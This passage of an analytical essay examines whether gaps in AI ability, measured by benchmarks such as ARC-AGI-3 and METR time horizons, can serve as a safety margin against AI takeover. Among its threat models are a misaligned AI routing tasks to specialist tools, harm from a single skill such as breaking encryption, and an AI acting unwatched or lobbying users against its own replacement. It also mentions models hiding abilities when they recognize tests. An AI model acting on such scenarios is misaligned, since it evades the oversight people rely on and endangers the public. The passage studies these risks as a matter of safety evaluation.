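An AI might also learn the missing skill. One commenter pointed out that educated people don't need special training in each new subject, because they can teach themselves from books. Another replied that intelligent people still differ greatly in what they can learn. titotal thought the speed of learning would depend on the kind of practice available. Go programs went from beating good players to beating the best within months because they could play against themselves at machine speed. Self-driving cars took much longer than people expected, partly because rare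 events on the road happen only at real-world speed. titotal expected most of the work of a takeover to be more like driving than like Go.

### Abilities that companies want to sell

titotal's argument also assumes that developers have little reason to fix flaws outside an AI's job. But the job may include many of the dangerous skills. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises improvements in professional work, coding and computer use, and has a section on cybersecurity. Much of this was on the list of abilities that one of titotal's readers thought a takeover would require.

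Cybersecurity is the clearest case of overlap. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first. OpenAI offered the model only to approved security customers, which limits who can use it but does not remove its ability to find flaws.

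Developers also want AI systems that can help build better ones. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This ability is a particular problem for anyone relying on an AI's weaknesses, because an AI that has it may be able to remove weaknesses that its developers left alone.

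titotal replied that companies pay for plenty of systems that are hopeless outside their own field, and that nobody is eager to teach quantum mechanics to an image generator. In his view, the best AI for each task will be a specialist. He compared this to a relay race in which a runner, a cyclist and a swimmer would easily beat the world's best triathlete. What looks like a general AI might then be a manager that passes work to specialists. The manager would not have to be especially clever, so people could replace one that rebelled.

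Another reader observed that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, whereas a person tends to improve in one or two fields from year to year. If a general model's skills improve together, it could surpass the best humans in every relevant field while remaining worse than a specialist AI in each one.

Some recent evidence suggests that specialist models keep an advantage, though it comes from Partly, a company that sells an AI model for car repair. Partly (2026) reports that its model identified the exact variant of 19 out of every 20 cars, while the best general model identified 4. The gap was much smaller for finding the right part, where Partly's model scored 75 percent and the best general model scored 63 percent.

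A misaligned general AI doesn't have to match a specialized system that it can use. A language model that plays chess badly can run Stockfish, and one that can't identify a car could send the question to Partly's model. The gap in ability therefore limits a general AI only as long as people control which other systems it can use, and companies increasingly sell agents that can use many tools.

One commenter hoped for an AI that was superhuman at alignment research but too incompetent elsewhere to take over. The commenter doubted that such an AI was possible but gave it at least a 10 percent chance. The overlap problem arises here too, because an AI that researches how people supervise AI systems also learns how that supervision fails.

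### How quickly weaknesses disappeared in 2026

Most tests of AI measure performance on familiar kinds of work. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize organization released in March 2026, comes closer to measuring performance in unfamiliar domains. It is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a way to win. People can solve all the games, and the score compares how many actions a model needs with how many a typical person needs.

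The best model scored 0.50 percent at the release. The Decoder reported an additional test of Claude Opus 4.6 with a custom harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The model scored 97.1 percent in a game it had been set up for and 0 percent in an unfamiliar one. A safety margin would need this kind of gap, with high competence in the intended work and almost none outside it.

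Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the harness that allows a like-for-like comparison, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model kept notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. When testers also let it write and run programs, it built a small set of tools for each game. One tool checked its predictions against what it then observed. The dust-collecting robot could learn how easily flowerpots tip by checking its predictions in the same way.

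ARC Prize found that once a model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more actions than people even when they succeeded. With a more helpful harness, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels. This pattern is bad for detection because, if models pass quickly from understanding nothing to playing well, there may be few recognizable failures in between.

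Progress was also fast in tasks closer to real harm. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step cyberattack, models went from completing 16 steps on average to completing all 32 in some runs.

Some abilities appeared in areas few people were watching. OpenAI promoted Astra mainly for work on computers. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm the week after its release and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. After five tries, the result was remarkably good. In Artificial Analysis's robot test, Astra scored 46.1 out of 100, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched about 11 weeks later, scored 71.0.

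The public may see these changes late. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts how METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The data covered three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from the published report, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. If the most capable model is unreleased, tests of released models overstate the remaining capability margin.

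ARC-AGI-3 is limited as evidence about catastrophe because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them resembles a conspiracy among unpredictable people. It shows that models can quickly become competent in small, unfamiliar worlds where they can experiment freely and get a clear result each time.

### Gaps that remain

Models are still weaker where results are harder to judge. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also report that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot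 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The likely explanation is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. It has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. This partly supports titotal. A model can practice break-ins thousands of times because each one succeeds or fails within moments, but it may take months to find out whether a conspirator will keep a secret. We should therefore expect models to stay weak at the political parts of a takeover for longer than at the technical parts.

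Models also have room to improve at computer use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models carry out work on a computer, up from 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Average scores may not show how often a model finishes the whole job. In the robot test, which gave partial credit, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 71.0 but completed only 61 of its 100 attempts.

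Models are also less reliable than their best attempts suggest. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of financial and other analysis. If every question were equally hard, the model would have been right about 91 percent of the time on a single attempt, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. It could also be that the model always got some questions right and always got the others wrong. Only questions that the model always gets wrong would be a lasting barrier to an AI that can try repeatedly.

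METR's time horizons show the same difference between occasional and reliable success. A model's 50 percent horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Its 80 percent horizon is the length it completes four times in five, which is much shorter. METR's original analysis assumed that difficulty rises steadily each time the length of a task doubles. In that case

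chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × d))

where d is the number of times we would have to double the task's length to reach the 50 percent horizon, and s measures how steeply success falls. For tasks longer than the horizon, d is negative. The next table uses an invented model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and s = 0.6.

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
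| 50% | 16 hours |
| 20% | 79 hours |
| 1% | 3,200 hours |

An employer who wants dependable work will look at the top two rows, but the last row is more relevant to safety because it describes tasks that the model almost always fails. On these figures, a dangerous task would have to take a person more than a year and a half of full-time work before the model's chance of success fell to 1 percent. A low 80 percent horizon is therefore reassuring about plans that have to work the first time, but it is weak evidence about whether one of many attempts would succeed.

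The true curve is less regular than the formula. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The last row of the table could be wrong by a large factor, because it lies far beyond the task lengths at which the formula has fit well.

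AI's performance on real work may also lag behind its test results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on its own real tasks grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a computer can score them. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released the same detail. METR's estimate of a speed-up concerned Anthropic and easily measured tasks, so both findings could be correct.

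The physical gap is still large. Across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models got only five dishes into the rack. When the researchers added a breakable dish and told the models it was fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once. After attending a robotics conference, reporters from the newsletter ChinaTalk wrote in *Robots Still Suck* that robots able to act in the world without task-specific programming were still a long way off.

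### One model, two scores

Any score depends on the set-up as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9 percent on the same day with a second one. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and summarizes long histories to fit the model's working memory.

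| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Second harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the model scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the second harness than with maximum reasoning in the first. TNW also admitted that its earlier coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness.

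OpenAI had found the cause in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the game's record once it grew too long, so the model lost some of what it had worked out about the game. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent.

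OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an even larger effect. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, claims that with its harness Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. If that is right, models that seemed to lack the ability already had much of it. The gap would then have been narrower to begin with, and would have closed less quickly, than the official scores suggest.

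Some gains from a harness come from human knowledge built into it rather than from a hidden general ability in the model. The custom strategy that took Opus 4.6 to 97.1 percent in one game was useless in another, because people had designed it around their knowledge of the first. A harness that only preserves the model's own reasoning supplies no such knowledge. Testers can tell the two kinds of harness apart by trying them on situations that their designers have not seen.

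Set-up affects physical skills too. In an experiment by the robotics group Robocurve, Astra controlled robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. Without any change to the model, new controls raised its success rate from 5 of 10 attempts to all 10 and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4. Robocurve had developed the new controls with OpenAI's coding agent, so a misaligned AI that writes good code might be able to improve its own set-up in the same way.

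A model that recognizes a test may also hide an ability on purpose. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

The rate at which a gap is closing may be easier to measure than its size. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The time horizons' doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, as in METR's original chart, that is almost five months of progress.

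Engineers can crash a car and learn roughly what would happen in a real accident, and if they miss a problem, the usual result is a few accidents and a recall. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* argues that nobody can run a comparable test of what an AI will do when it has a real opportunity to take control of the world. The argument is about how the AI would choose to behave, but its ability is hard to test for a similar reason. Although people can test the separate skills a takeover might need, they cannot stage the takeover to see whether the AI would fail.

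### Harm from a single ability

A long list of required skills is reassuring only if serious harm needs all of them. In *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, the forum writer yrimon argued that an AI well short of superintelligence could do grave damage before a stronger one exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky has defined a powerful AI as one that can invent and deploy biotechnology at least ten years ahead of human experts. An AI that could only bribe people into starting a nuclear war would not meet that definition, but the result might be just as disastrous. Readers suggested other cases that depend mainly on one skill, such as designing a virus or deceiving a missile crew with faked video.

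Narrow plans are also likely to be short. At 90 percent reliability per step, a 32-step plan succeeds 3 percent of the time, but a three-step plan succeeds 73 percent of the time. The general weaknesses that make a takeover unlikely would do little to stop the shorter plan.

yrimon described two abilities that an AI might gain on the way to superintelligence. The first is getting away with significant actions that people don't want, which requires it to know when nobody is watching. The second is building a more capable successor that shares its goal. An AI with the first ability but not the second has reason to fear its own replacement. It might, for instance, urge all of its users to lobby politicians against the release of the next model. yrimon thought people should treat such an attempt as an alarm. A commenter doubted that an AI would be so careful, and thought a system built to do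 whatever task it was given might improve itself without checking whether its goal would survive.

Physical incompetence may offer some protection of another kind. One commenter argued that an AI would not want to eliminate humanity before robots could maintain the power plants and computers it runs on. Robots that cannot load a washing machine are far from able to do this. But the AI's dependence on people protects them from extinction only if it cares about its own future and understands what it depends on. This dependence would not stop an AI from doing limited harm, nor would it stop one that misjudged the consequences of its actions.

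titotal's reply to these arguments is that people would survive most such attacks and could respond. He imagined a flawed AI that kills ten million people before someone stops it. The regulation and security that followed would make it much harder for the next AI to do the same.

This is a reasonable argument that narrow competence is unlikely to end in takeover, but it still allows for ten million deaths. An AI can be far from capable of takeover and still be close to capable of causing a disaster on that scale, so a developer who claims that an AI is too weak to be dangerous has to say which danger they mean.

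The reply also assumes that the attack leaves people's means of responding intact. Modern societies rely on some defenses almost everywhere, so an AI could do widespread damage with a single ability. In early December 2026, US security agencies issued a statement about recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and the government and several large technology companies urged a rapid switch to new encryption. thezvi, in *AI #197*, treated this as a warning that AI will gain abilities people had not considered, though the details were still unclear. Encryption protects banks, hospitals and the communications that governments would use in an emergency, so an AI that could break it would not have to be good at much else.

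### What a developer would have to show

A developer who wants to rely on a measured weakness would have to say which harm it prevents and show that every practical plan for causing that harm requires the missing skill. If another AI, a person or an ordinary program could supply the skill, the developer would also have to show that the AI cannot get that help. For the robot that lifted boxes with its palms, the developer would have to test whether it could move a box by any method, not just whether it could close its fingers.

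The tests would have to use the best available harness and tools, and some tuning to bring the ability out. People who did not build the model should be free to try other set-ups, because its developers may have missed a setting that triples the score. For a dangerous ability, they could use a harmless task that needs the same skill, but someone would have to check that the two tasks are equally hard for the model.

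A few failures are not enough to show that an AI can't do a task. If it fails in all of 30 independent runs, we can be 95 percent confident only that its chance of success is below about 10 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 failures in a row. Even a 1 percent chance may be too high if many copies can try. If each of 1,200 agents had that chance, we would expect about 12 to succeed, and 1,200 is the number in the group that OpenAI was testing before the Hugging Face attack.

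The developer would have to repeat the tests before using any new model internally, and again whenever someone gave a model new tools, a longer memory or more access. It would also have to retest unchanged models from time to time, because people keep finding better ways to use them. Suppose the best current model has a 1 percent chance of completing a dangerous task, and horizons double every four months. The figures behind the earlier table then imply that the best model available would have a chance of about 2.4 percent after six months, 6 percent after a year and 27 percent after two years. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.50 percent to 62.7 percent in under six months, so a developer who tested once a year could have missed the whole change.

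This standard is easiest to meet for technical skills, which are also the skills that training improves fastest. A developer can run a simulated break-in 300 times, but nobody can stage even one worldwide conspiracy to confirm that the AI would fail at it.
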